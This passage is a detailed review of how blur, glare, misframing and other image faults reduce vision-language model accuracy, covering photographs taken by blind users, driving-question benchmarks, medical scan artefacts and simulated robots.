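*Response Wide Shut?* provides indirect evidence that distortions do harm by damaging the inside of patches. Cutting pictures into 16 pieces and shuffling them lowered LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy by only 2.3 points, while reducing the pictures to outlines lowered it by 15.1. LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern. It divides a picture into 24 × 24 patches, so each shuffled piece covers roughly 6 × 6 patches, and most patches stay intact. These models therefore seem to recognize objects more by local texture, which damage within patches would destroy, than by overall shape. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and a direct test would apply the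 same distortion to encoders that differ only in patch size.

Another explanation concerns the frequencies in an image. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a wall shading from light to dark, and high frequencies are fine details such as edges and print. Blur removes high frequencies, while noise adds them. In *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders favour low frequencies because taking weighted averages to mix information between patches smooths out detail.

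They base this on LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with 19 kinds of image damage. On questions about text in photographs, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45% under the strongest zoom blur but only to about 53% under the strongest Gaussian noise. They did not measure frequencies inside the model, and their explanation could fit almost any result. An encoder that smooths out high frequencies should be partly protected from fine noise, yet they use the same tendency to explain why impulse noise, which scatters black and white pixels, is so harmful. In one section they describe glass blur as the least harmful blur for reading text, and in another as one of the most harmful.

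The corrections tried by Piórczyński and colleagues suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation. A weighted version applied throughout the encoder regained 5.7 points for altered contrast, 3.2 for defocus blur and 2.6 for fog, but almost nothing for pixelation. Defocus blur and pixelation both remove fine detail, so whether the damage is smooth across the image may matter more. But pixelation also adds sharp edges between its blocks, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

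### Attention to the object

A third explanation is that attention shifts between the object and the scene. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each token when it produces the next one. Merlo and colleagues measured the ratio of attention on the object to attention on the rest of the picture while LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B named the object.

This ratio was higher when the model named the object correctly, mainly in the middle layers (7 to 15), both in their edited scenes and in the real photographs in VISIONS. When moderate noise covered the object, attention to it tended to rise in the cases the model got right, but attention fell when the noise was severe. Merlo and colleagues interpret the rise as compensation for the noise.

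It is unclear whether the extra attention caused the right answers. A large object covers more tokens, so it can receive more attention and also be easier to name. Objects that fitted the scene poorly received more attention than the original ones, even though the model named far fewer of them correctly. The researchers altered the images but not the attention. A better test would be to raise the attention weights on the object directly and check whether accuracy improves.

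Xing and colleagues use attention to explain the visual-quality paradox, in which damage sometimes raises accuracy. They measured how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer drew on each region of the image, relative to its attention when asked for a general description. They then calculated the entropy of this map, a measure of how widely the attention is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attention on region i. If LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention evenly over its 576 patches, the entropy would be 9.2 bits, and if it put all its attention on one patch, the entropy would be zero.

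On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, entropy generally fell when the images were damaged, and fell further as the damage got worse. Xing and colleagues conclude that damage makes the model focus on the relevant regions. But entropy measures only how concentrated attention is, not where it falls, and their evidence on location is one example picture. Accuracy on questions with images rose by less than a percentage point with noise or blur, and fell by more than a point with snow or fog. Sui and colleagues also found that mild damage can raise accuracy, but they describe unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones, which could happen without sharper focus.

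Xing and colleagues' other evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They applied it to clean and noisy versions of a picture of a germinating plant. Relevant words appeared from layers 7 to 9 with both versions. At the last layer, one image token gave "plants" with the noisy version and irrelevant words with the clean one. The last-layer difference comes from one token in one picture, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't directly measure visual understanding.

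### Scene information in a single object

Background and object are also hard to separate inside a model, because the vectors for an object's patches pick up information from its surroundings. Vilas and colleagues compared the vectors for an object in its full scene with those for the same object alone on grey. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.57 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.68 in InternVL3.5-14B, where 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction.

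The models identified objects more accurately when the objects' vectors changed less, even after the researchers accounted for size. This correlation may not be causal, since a distinctive object might be both easier to name and less affected by its surroundings.

The models could also infer a scene from an object they had misidentified. Shown only the object, LLaVA picked the right scene out of eight in 42% of these cases and InternVL in 31%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A model might therefore get a sense of the scene from a blurred object it can't name, though the study didn't test degraded images of objects.

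Vilas and colleagues used a method like the logit lens on the image tokens to see where this information appears. In both models, from the first layer onward, the signal for the correct scene was stronger when the model went on to answer correctly. The signal's AUROC peaked at about 0.8.

The logit lens was much less informative about whether a scene was indoors or outdoors. In LLaVA, the signal for the correct answer predicted success worse than chance in most layers, even though the model answered nearly all of these questions correctly. A logit lens can therefore miss information that a model uses, which is another reason not to rely on it alone to explain the effects of damage.

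## Evidence from photographs taken by blind people

Photographs taken by blind people contain the real faults that programs can only imitate by damaging clean images. The most detailed study of these photographs is *It's trained by non-disabled people*, by Kapil Garg, Xinru Tang and colleagues, published at the CHI conference in 2026. It combines a survey of blind and low-vision people with a test of four VLMs on the 1,859 product photographs mentioned earlier. The models lost much more accuracy than in most experiments with artificial damage.

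### What users report

In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States who regularly used AI tools to describe images. About 77% used them at least weekly to identify products. The most popular tools were Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, two apps made for blind people, and 38% used ChatGPT.

Roughly two-thirds of respondents said they would use mostly or only AI to read a food label or to identify toiletries or an unknown item at home. For medication labels the share was 45%, even though several tools carry warnings against this use. When safety mattered most, 54% preferred sighted help, but 56% preferred AI when personal privacy mattered most, often to avoid embarrassment.

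Respondents rated how often they encountered various errors, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). The most common was a caption that was accurate but left out something critical (3.8), such as "beans" without the kind of bean. Partly correct captions scored 3.3 and completely invented ones 2.7. One respondent's tool misidentified canned pears as peaches, which the respondent's husband is very allergic to.

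These ratings probably understate the problem because people can report only the errors they notice. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked a caption with a sighted person. Garg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants caught only half of an object recognizer's mistakes.

Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Most needed two or three attempts, and nearly half needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. Some had other disabilities that made it hard to hold a phone still.

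The apps' guidance often doesn't help people correct the fault. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring a product or barcode into view. Of the 41 people who commented on this feature, 27 had mixed or negative experiences, partly because they first had to turn the product around to find the barcode. Be My AI comments on a photograph only after the user has taken it, and one respondent found it "tough to figure out sometimes if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue". Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph had failed.

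### How the researchers chose and labelled the photographs

The photographs come from VizWiz, a phone app through which blind people sent pictures to sighted helpers, usually with a question. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned these questions into a public dataset. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) released more than 39,000 of the photographs with five captions each.

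Garg and colleagues combined those captions with the quality labels from *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*. Across the whole collection, at least two of five crowdworkers marked 56% of photographs as badly framed, 41% as blurred and 18% as needing rotation. Excess brightness, darkness and obstruction each affected 4% to 6%. At least two workers found the content unrecognizable in 15% of photographs.

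The next table shows how the researchers narrowed the collection down.

| Stage | Photographs |
|---|---|
| VizWiz training photographs | 23,431 |
| Contain text, and at least three of five workers could caption them | 14,398 |
| Good: at least four workers saw no fault, and at most one reported any given fault | 2,599 |
| Poor: at least four workers agreed on a fault | 5,432 |
| Good and showing a single product | 729 |
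| Poor and showing a single product | 1,696 |
| Poor, after the researchers had confirmed the product | 1,130 |

About 44% of the captionable photographs with text belonged to neither group, because their faults were slight or the workers disagreed. The test therefore compares clearly good photographs with clearly poor ones. Accuracy on slightly flawed photographs probably lies in between.

The last step made the products in the poor group easier to identify. The four researchers who labelled the products dropped photographs when they were unsure or disagreed about the product. This shrank the poor group by a third, while the good group stayed at 729 photographs. For each poor photograph in the final set, at most one of the five crowdworkers had called it unrecognizable.

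The researchers then had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B caption every photograph, and judged all 7,436 captions by hand. Automatic scores mostly measure how closely a caption's wording matches a reference, so a caption that says "Diet Coke" can score well for a photograph of a Coke Zero can. The judges didn't know which model had written each caption, and they saw the photographs in random order. On a trial set of 200 captions, their agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

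A caption had to give the right product, brand and variety to count as correct. The judges accepted small spelling mistakes but failed a caption that described fried chicken as grilled. They were occasionally more lenient and passed a Molmo caption that attributed Honey Nut Cheerios to Kellogg's instead of General Mills.

The prompt told the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. This made the captions easier to compare but discouraged the models from warning that they couldn't read a label. The results therefore show how often a model can identify a product, but are a weaker guide to how often it would mislead someone if it were allowed to express doubt.

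### Accuracy by model and fault

All four models did well on good photographs taken by blind people, and much worse on poor ones.

| Correct captions (%) | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good photographs | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| All poor photographs | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
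| Misframing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and misframing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Misframing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| Blur, misframing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 1.5% on good photographs to 25.1% on poor ones. A model could almost never guess the product, brand and variety without an image, so nearly all of the accuracy on good photographs comes from the image. On poor photographs, GPT-4.1 therefore lost about 24% of the accuracy it gained from the image, and Molmo lost 58%.

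Differences between models on good photographs did not reliably predict the differences on poor ones. Molmo was 12 points behind GPT-4.1 on good photographs and 39 points behind on poor ones. Gemini scored lower than GPT-4.1 on good photographs but matched it when the only fault was blur. Molmo had particular trouble with rotation. Only 55 photographs had rotation as their sole fault, but Molmo also scored lowest on every combination of faults that included rotation.

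The models made some errors by guessing from the few details still visible. One photograph showed a blue twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "zero" in view but the brand name cut off. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, and the other three models called it Pepsi. Such guesses were sometimes right. GPT-4.1 and Gemini identified a package of Tide Pods from parts of its name, but someone who can't see the package may find a wrong guess just as convincing.

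Other captions were counted as incorrect because they left out information, so the 25% error rate for GPT-4.1 includes incomplete captions as well as false ones. In a blurred, sideways picture of Mucinex, a cough medicine, half of the "M" was out of frame. GPT-4.1 and Gemini still named the brand but left out "maximum strength". When the photographer moved the camera slightly and brought the whole "M" into view, three of the four models gave a correct caption.

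### What the regression adds

To separate the effects of the faults, Garg and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct caption. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For GPT-4.1 and a product with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text, their equation is

ln(odds) = 3.640 − 2.141B − 1.861F − 1.584R + 1.189BF + 0.584BR + 1.037FR − 0.561BFR

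B, F and R equal 1 if the photograph is blurred, misframed or rotated, respectively, and 0 otherwise. With no faults, the odds of being correct are e^3.640, or about 38 to 1, which is an accuracy of 97.4%. Blur alone multiplies the odds by e^(−2.141), or 0.117, which lowers them to about 4.5 to 1, an accuracy of 81.7%. Accuracy falls by only 16 percentage points, despite the 88% fall in the odds, because the odds were so high to begin with.

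The interaction terms, which multiply two or three faults together, allow the effect of a fault to depend on which others are present. The table shows what the equation predicts with and without them.

| GPT-4.1 accuracy (%) | Predicted | Predicted without interactions | Observed, all packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Blur | 81.7 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
| Blur, misframing and rotation | 57.5 | 12.5 | 63.6 |

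Without interactions, each fault would cut the odds by its full factor regardless of the others, and accuracy with all three faults would be only 12.5%. The positive terms for pairs of faults offset most of that fall, and the negative term for all three slightly reduces this offset. The observed accuracy of 63.6% is higher than the predicted 57.5% partly because it includes rounded labels, such as those on cans, for which the equation predicts 70%.

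Garg and colleagues conclude that once a photograph is bad enough, further faults matter less. That may be true, but much of the interaction comes from measuring losses in odds rather than percentage points. Individually, the three faults lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 20.2, 14.9 and 9.4 percentage points. If these losses added up, accuracy with all three faults would be 54%. The observed accuracy was 63.6%, but with so few photographs the difference could be due to chance.

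The selection of photographs may also have weakened the combined effect. Photographs with three severe faults would often be unidentifiable, so the researchers would have excluded them. The three-fault photographs that remained may therefore have had milder blur or better framing than those with a single fault. The regression can't correct for this because it includes only whether each fault was present, not its severity.

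The coefficient of −2.141 comes from a regression on all four models together, which assumes that faults combine in the same way for each model. A separate regression for GPT-4.1 gives −2.783 for blur, a 94% fall in the odds. This second regression matches the observed accuracy almost exactly, but it would match any data that closely because it has eight coefficients for eight combinations of faults.

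The joint regression also treats the four captions of each photograph as independent, which makes its results look more certain than they are. The main effects of blur, misframing and rotation are large enough that this doesn't undermine them. But the blur-rotation interaction and the three-way interaction were only weakly significant, and neither was significant for GPT-4.1 alone.

### Other studies of natural photographs

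In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), Massiceti, Longden and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels. Average accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on two collections of photographs taken by blind and low-vision users than on two collections of web images.

Poor image quality explains only part of that gap. CLIP was also worse at recognizing objects such as guide canes and Braille devices, which are rare in its training data. In ORBIT, one of the blind users' collections, accuracy was 58.9% for ordinary objects and 36.5% for objects that only blind people use.

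Massiceti and colleagues used regression to estimate the effect of each fault while holding the others constant. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Fault | ORBIT | VizWiz-Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 11 | 1 |
| Rotation or unusual viewpoint | 9 | 8 |
| Obstruction | 9 | 14 |
| Poor lighting | 23 | 8 |

Badly framed pictures in ORBIT were easier to recognize than well-framed ones. The photographers had started each video with the camera close to the object and then moved back, so the frames that cut off part of the object also showed it at its largest. The same problem can arise in any study of natural photographs, because a fault can come with something else that helps or harms the model.

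In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, a dataset of 8,900 photographs labelled with 200 broad categories of object. They found that 100 image classifiers struggled with its flawed pictures.

A diary study better reflects everyday use. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence, and users could then ask questions. About 92% of the 551 descriptions contained nothing false, but 22% of the answers to follow-up questions were wholly or partly wrong. This share was 35% for questions about text or graphics, and the errors included wrong cooking times and medicine doses.

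This contrast helps explain why GPT-4o could seem reliable in the diary study while GPT-4.1 failed on a quarter of the poor product photographs. A one-sentence description that omitted the brand would still have counted as accurate. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also excluded 77 unanswerable questions, some of them about very blurry pictures, from their error rates. When text was unreadable, the model still tended to give a confident answer. The study doesn't compare good and poor photographs, so it can't show how many of the errors came from image quality.

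### Why the losses exceed those in most artificial tests

GPT-4.1's loss of 23.6 points on poor photographs is far larger than the average losses of about 2 to 3.5 points that Saxena and colleagues found for several models on MMBench. It is also far larger than the loss in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), where artificial blur lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy in transcribing diagrams by at most 1.2 points.

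One reason is that faults often occur together in real photographs, as they did in 59% of the poor product photographs. But GPT-4.1 lost 15.7 points on photographs with a single fault, so combinations of faults account for only about a third of its total loss.

Misframing is another reason, because it can leave the brand name out of the picture altogether, rather than making it harder to read as blur and noise do. Most artificial tests don't include misframing, even when they combine several faults. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), for example, applies blur, noise, compression and shrinking together until a model no longer recognizes the picture, but acknowledges that this doesn't cover natural problems such as obstruction.

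The task also matters a great deal. Garg and colleagues required a complete product name with no answer options, and whether a caption was correct often depended on small print. Blur lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 1 point when the task was to assign VizWiz photographs to broad categories, but it lowered GPT-4.1's by 20 points when the task was to name products. The comparison is rough because the models and the selections of photographs differ. But GPT-4.1 is much more capable than CLIP, so the harder task is a likely explanation for its larger drop.

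Artificial damage can also greatly reduce performance when a task depends on reading labels. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 described scientific figures. Rotating the figures lowered the descriptions' quality scores by an average of 19.4 points, while adding noise made almost no difference. A program can reproduce rotation exactly, so this suggests that some of the gap between artificial and natural tests comes from which faults and questions the tests use.

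*Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* tested five existing programs that score image quality, including some trained on artificially damaged pictures. None could separate recognizable VizWiz photographs from unrecognizable ones. The paper suggests two possible reasons. Natural faults may look different from simulated ones, and an ugly picture can still show its subject clearly.

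Researchers disagree about whether models learn to handle flawed images in training. *Response Wide Shut?* describes VLMs as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain plenty of them. Garg and colleagues suggest that the four models trained on sharp images and never learned to handle blur. Neither paper tests its explanation.

A fairer comparison would be to artificially damage the 729 good photographs and score the new captions by the same rules. If accuracy fell as far as it did on the poor photographs, the task would explain most of the difference. Garg and colleagues point out that their dataset could support this comparison.

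The two groups of photographs were not matched copies, so some of the 23.6-point loss could come from differences between the products in them. Packaging shape and dense text are unlikely causes, because GPT-4.1 scored only 73.9% on poor photographs that had neither a rounded label nor a large text panel.

### Newer models and other photographs

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a retest of these photographs on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) uses VizWiz photographs, but it tests whether small models can locate the part of a picture that supports an answer. Newer models may well read blurred labels better, as the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash suggest. They can't read a brand name outside the frame, although a system could ask for another photograph.

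The photographs were also all public by 2020, so newer phones may produce less blur, and newer models may have seen some of the pictures during training. Both would tend to raise accuracy in a retest without making models better at handling a given level of blur.

The results cover one task, identifying a single packaged product, mostly from an English-speaking country. The researchers couldn't reliably label expiry dates or ingredient lists, which many users also want to read. They also kept only products that sighted people could identify, so GPT-4.1's accuracy would probably be lower than 74.9% on all the poor product photographs that blind people take.

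## Tests and field records from driving, medicine and robotics

Blur and bad framing did so much harm in product photographs because the answer was often in small print. In driving, medicine and robotics too, the effect of a poor image depends largely on how much the task needs the image. Models can answer many driving questions from the text alone, so their scores barely change when the picture gets worse, but a simulated robot almost always fails once its cameras go black. Crash records from public roads differ from these tests because they involve real glare and fog and a system in everyday use.

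### Driving questions that need no image

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of questions about pictures from a car's cameras. The questions cover what other road users are doing (perception), what they will do next (prediction), what the car should do (planning), and how the car is about to steer and change speed (behaviour). Twelve models answered them using clean pictures, pictures affected by 15 kinds of damage, such as snow, water on the lens or a failed camera, and completely black pictures.

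The questions came from an earlier collection, DriveLM, in which 78.6% of the behaviour answers were "Going Straight", so a model could have reached that score on those questions by giving the same answer every time. For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues balanced the answers and removed questions that depended heavily on seeing several frames in sequence.

For open-ended questions, another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded each answer and its explanation. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with black ones. Advice such as keeping a safe distance sounds sensible on any road, and the grader gave it credit even when GPT-4o could not see the road.

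Multiple-choice accuracy is a stricter measure because a fluent explanation can't raise it. The table covers the seven models for which the paper compares clean and black pictures.

| Accuracy (%) | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
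| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Random choice | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| People | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |

On perception questions, the first four models did about as well without the picture as with it, so their visual gain was close to zero. They could guess because each question names the camera and the object's position in the frame, and cars in the same position are usually doing the same thing. A stable score on damaged pictures is therefore no evidence that these models are robust.

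The other three models lost 20 to 37 points, so they did use the pictures. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B scored below chance with black pictures, possibly because they declined to answer. Such refusals would inflate their visual gain.

Most models did little better than guessing on the behaviour task even with clean pictures, so degrading the pictures could hardly lower their accuracy. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per task and a standard error of about 3 points. Many of the small differences in the table could therefore be due to chance.

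People's score on behaviour questions fell from 69.5 with clean pictures to 54.1 with damaged ones, so the damage did remove useful information. Most models' scores, however, hardly changed.

### Whether models mention the damage

Models rarely mentioned the damage unless the question mentioned it. When Xie and colleagues named the fault in the question, for example by asking about important objects "in the snowy day", GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points on average and LLaVA-NeXT's by nearly 20. The models also replied more often that they couldn't tell from the picture. Xie and colleagues conclude that models have some awareness of damage but don't act on that awareness unless prompted.

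The models may instead have relied on the question's description of the picture as damaged. A useful control would be to describe a clean picture as damaged and see whether accuracy falls by the same amount.

Asking a model to pick the type of damage from a list is a more direct test. Qwen2-VL-7B identified weather effects 77% of the time and GPT-4o 57%. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 identified weather effects 70% of the time but transmission errors only 10%. Yet LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" to questions about movement under every kind of damage, so its ability to recognize snow had no effect on those answers.

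A high score on corrupted driving images can also come from extra text. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports 96% accuracy under severe corruption for a competition entry. The prompt listed the type, position and distance of each surrounding object, taken from the dataset's annotations. The model was also instructed that no other objects existed and that it must not use words such as "maybe". A car on the road has no such annotations and would have to build the list from its own sensors, so the result is weak evidence of robust vision.

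### Glare and confidence

The performance of newer models still varies widely from one set of driving questions to another. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models with at most 10 billion parameters, a limit they chose because a car needs fast answers. DriveFusionQA and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 were built for driving, and the other three are general models. The researchers added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches that imitate an obstructed lens, and glare caused the largest single drop in performance.

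| Accuracy, clean → glare (%) | NuScenes-QA-mini | DrivingVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 55.8 → 56.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 53.8 → 52.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 45.5 → 45.0 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 50.4 → 50.9 |

The questions in NuScenes-QA-mini are about which objects are present, how many there are and what state they are in, so a bright spot that hides a car can change the answer. DrivingVQA comes from French driving-theory tests, which also depend on knowing the rules of the road. The language prior probably explains much of the difference, but the study included no test without images to confirm this. The glare could also have been harsher on one set than on the other, because its radius was 150 to 300 pixels whatever the size of the picture, so it would cover a larger share of a small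 picture.

Glare was the worst fault for some models but not all. On NuScenes-QA-mini, fog, motion blur and lens obstruction each lowered Qwen3.5's score by at most 1.5 points, but lens obstruction lowered Alpamayo's by 6.4 points, more than glare did (4.9).

Qwen3.5's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare raised its calibration error from 0.495 to 0.634 and lowered its accuracy from 42% to 30%. Its average confidence was about 92% with clean pictures and 93% with glare, assuming it was overconfident at every level of confidence. Mammen and colleagues also used an uncertainty score that takes into account how much an answer depends on the relevant parts of the picture. The score's AUROC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

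DriveFusionQA's accuracy on the same questions rose slightly under all four kinds of damage, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to between 0.55 and 0.60, a drop that checking accuracy alone would have missed. Alpamayo was an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.52 to as much as 0.61. On DrivingVQA, every model's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, so the score was almost useless for finding errors even before any damage.

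The study's two tests of spatial reasoning add little evidence. One, STRIDE-QA Bench, has questions about quantities such as distances, and no model got more than 20% right under any condition. The other, Open Spatial Reasoning, has only 50 questions, so the rise in Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42% to 50% with glare is a difference of four questions. Alpamayo's percentages would fit 44 to 47 answers but not 50, so some of its answers probably went unscored.

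### A trial of visual evidence augmentation

Mammen and colleagues then tried to improve the same models with visual evidence augmentation, which requires no training. This method uses a model's own attention to estimate which parts of a picture matter for the question, and emphasizes those parts before the model answers. The table shows three different outcomes on NuScenes-QA-mini.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Glare | Drop (points) |
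|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, augmented | 41.9 | 34.9 | 7.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B, augmented | 58.0 | 48.3 | 9.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 7.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, augmented | 40.5 | 34.8 | 5.7 |

With augmentation, Qwen3.5 recovered about two-fifths of the accuracy it had lost to glare, and its accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same. Alpamayo improved in both conditions, but it improved more on clean pictures, so the gap between its clean and glare accuracy nearly doubled. LLaVA-OneVision's gap shrank only because its accuracy fell more on clean pictures than on pictures with glare. The gap alone would therefore wrongly suggest that augmentation helped LLaVA-OneVision and harmed Alpamayo.

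With augmentation, Alpamayo gained 7.4 points on DrivingVQA with clean pictures and 6.7 to 7.8 with damaged ones. Augmentation seems to have made it better at answering the questions in general, without making it more resistant to image damage. Part of the gain may come from the longer answer limit, which was 512 tokens in the augmented DrivingVQA runs and 128 in the ordinary ones. If the comparison used those ordinary runs, some of their answers may have been cut off before the model reached a conclusion.

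On STRIDE-QA Bench, the method raised Qwen3.5's score by 5.5 to 8.6 points but lowered Alpamayo's by 1.3 to 4.1. Mammen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo's losses to questions that depend on movement over time, which the method adds no information about. But Qwen3.5 improved on questions from the same set.

Higher accuracy didn't always bring more reliable confidence. On DrivingVQA, calibration generally improved for Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 but got worse for Alpamayo, whose accuracy improved the most.

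Augmentation usually added less than a second per question, but on STRIDE-QA Bench it added about 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA. A car at 100 km/h travels about 83 metres in that time.

### Faults in medical scans

Medical images have their own faults, called artefacts, which arise when a patient moves, a machine adds noise or an operator positions the scan badly. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) tested VLMs on brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina. The models had to decide whether each image was normal or diseased.

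The researchers used 200 images of each type, half of them diseased, and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. Weak artefacts left an image readable, while strong ones were meant to make it impossible to interpret, so the right response was to point out the poor quality.

| | Brain MRI | Retinal OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, original images | 64.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
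| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.3% | −9.1% | −10.5% |
| Approximate change in points | −2 | −5 | −6 |
| Images with strong artefacts flagged as poor | 19.4% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the losses are more serious than they look. Weak artefacts removed about 15% of the models' advantage over guessing on MRI and more than half of it on OCT and X-rays. These shares are rough, partly because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers.

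The averages also combine very different models. Llama 3.2 labelled most images diseased and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, labelled most of them normal, so their accuracy was close to chance even on the original X-rays. BiomedCLIP, another medical model, was the most accurate on the originals at 76.0%, but weak noise cut this to 46.6%.

Some artefacts improved accuracy. Cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MRI scans to 73.9%, a relative gain of 13.3%, probably by removing blank background around the brain. GPT-4o did better on MRI scans with uneven brightness, but it may only have refused fewer questions. Refusals had a large effect on its results. On X-rays with weak motion artefacts, GPT-4o found 81% of diseased cases when it had to answer with a single category and 33% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, because it then refused more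 often.

Artefacts can also look like disease. Healthy lungs appear dark on an X-ray, so anything that adds haze may resemble pneumonia. With weak artefacts, the Claude models caught more of the diseased X-rays but were less accurate overall, because they raised more false alarms on healthy ones.

MedGemma sometimes gave an explanation that contradicted its conclusion. With step-by-step prompts, this happened for 20% of the original X-rays and 43% of those with weak motion artefacts.

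How often strong artefacts were detected depended on the model and the type of artefact. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise and 82.5% of those with strong motion artefacts, while GPT-4o flagged only 23% of the scans with strong motion artefacts. The same Claude version flagged none of the rotated scans. Missing a rotation isn't necessarily a failure, because rotation hides nothing and a doctor can turn the image back. Including rotated scans therefore lowers the average detection rates without necessarily showing worse performance.

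The wording of the prompt mattered too. For one type of strong artefact in MRI scans, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of images when it could answer freely and 5% when it had to give a category. A hospital that asks for one-word answers to save time may therefore miss most of these warnings. The detection rate doesn't count false alarms, though, so a model that flagged every scan would score 100%.

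Cheng, Ong and colleagues also tested the models on retinal photographs with naturally occurring flaws, from a collection covering 147 Chinese hospitals. Most models were less accurate on flawed but readable photographs than on good ones. MedGemma had the largest relative fall in accuracy, 41%, mainly because it called many healthy eyes diseased. It was also the best at flagging photographs too poor to grade, catching 78% of them, so a model that is good at recognizing unusable images can still perform badly on flawed but readable ones.

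The models date from 2023 to 2025, and each accuracy figure for the scans has a standard error of about 3 points. Choosing between "normal" and "diseased" is also much simpler than making a diagnosis.

### Simulated robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, as a VLM does, but outputs movements for a robot. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on simulated tasks such as picking up a named object. The tests changed one thing at a time, including the position of the camera watching the scene, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the background. The table gives the share of tasks that each of five models completed and the average for all ten.

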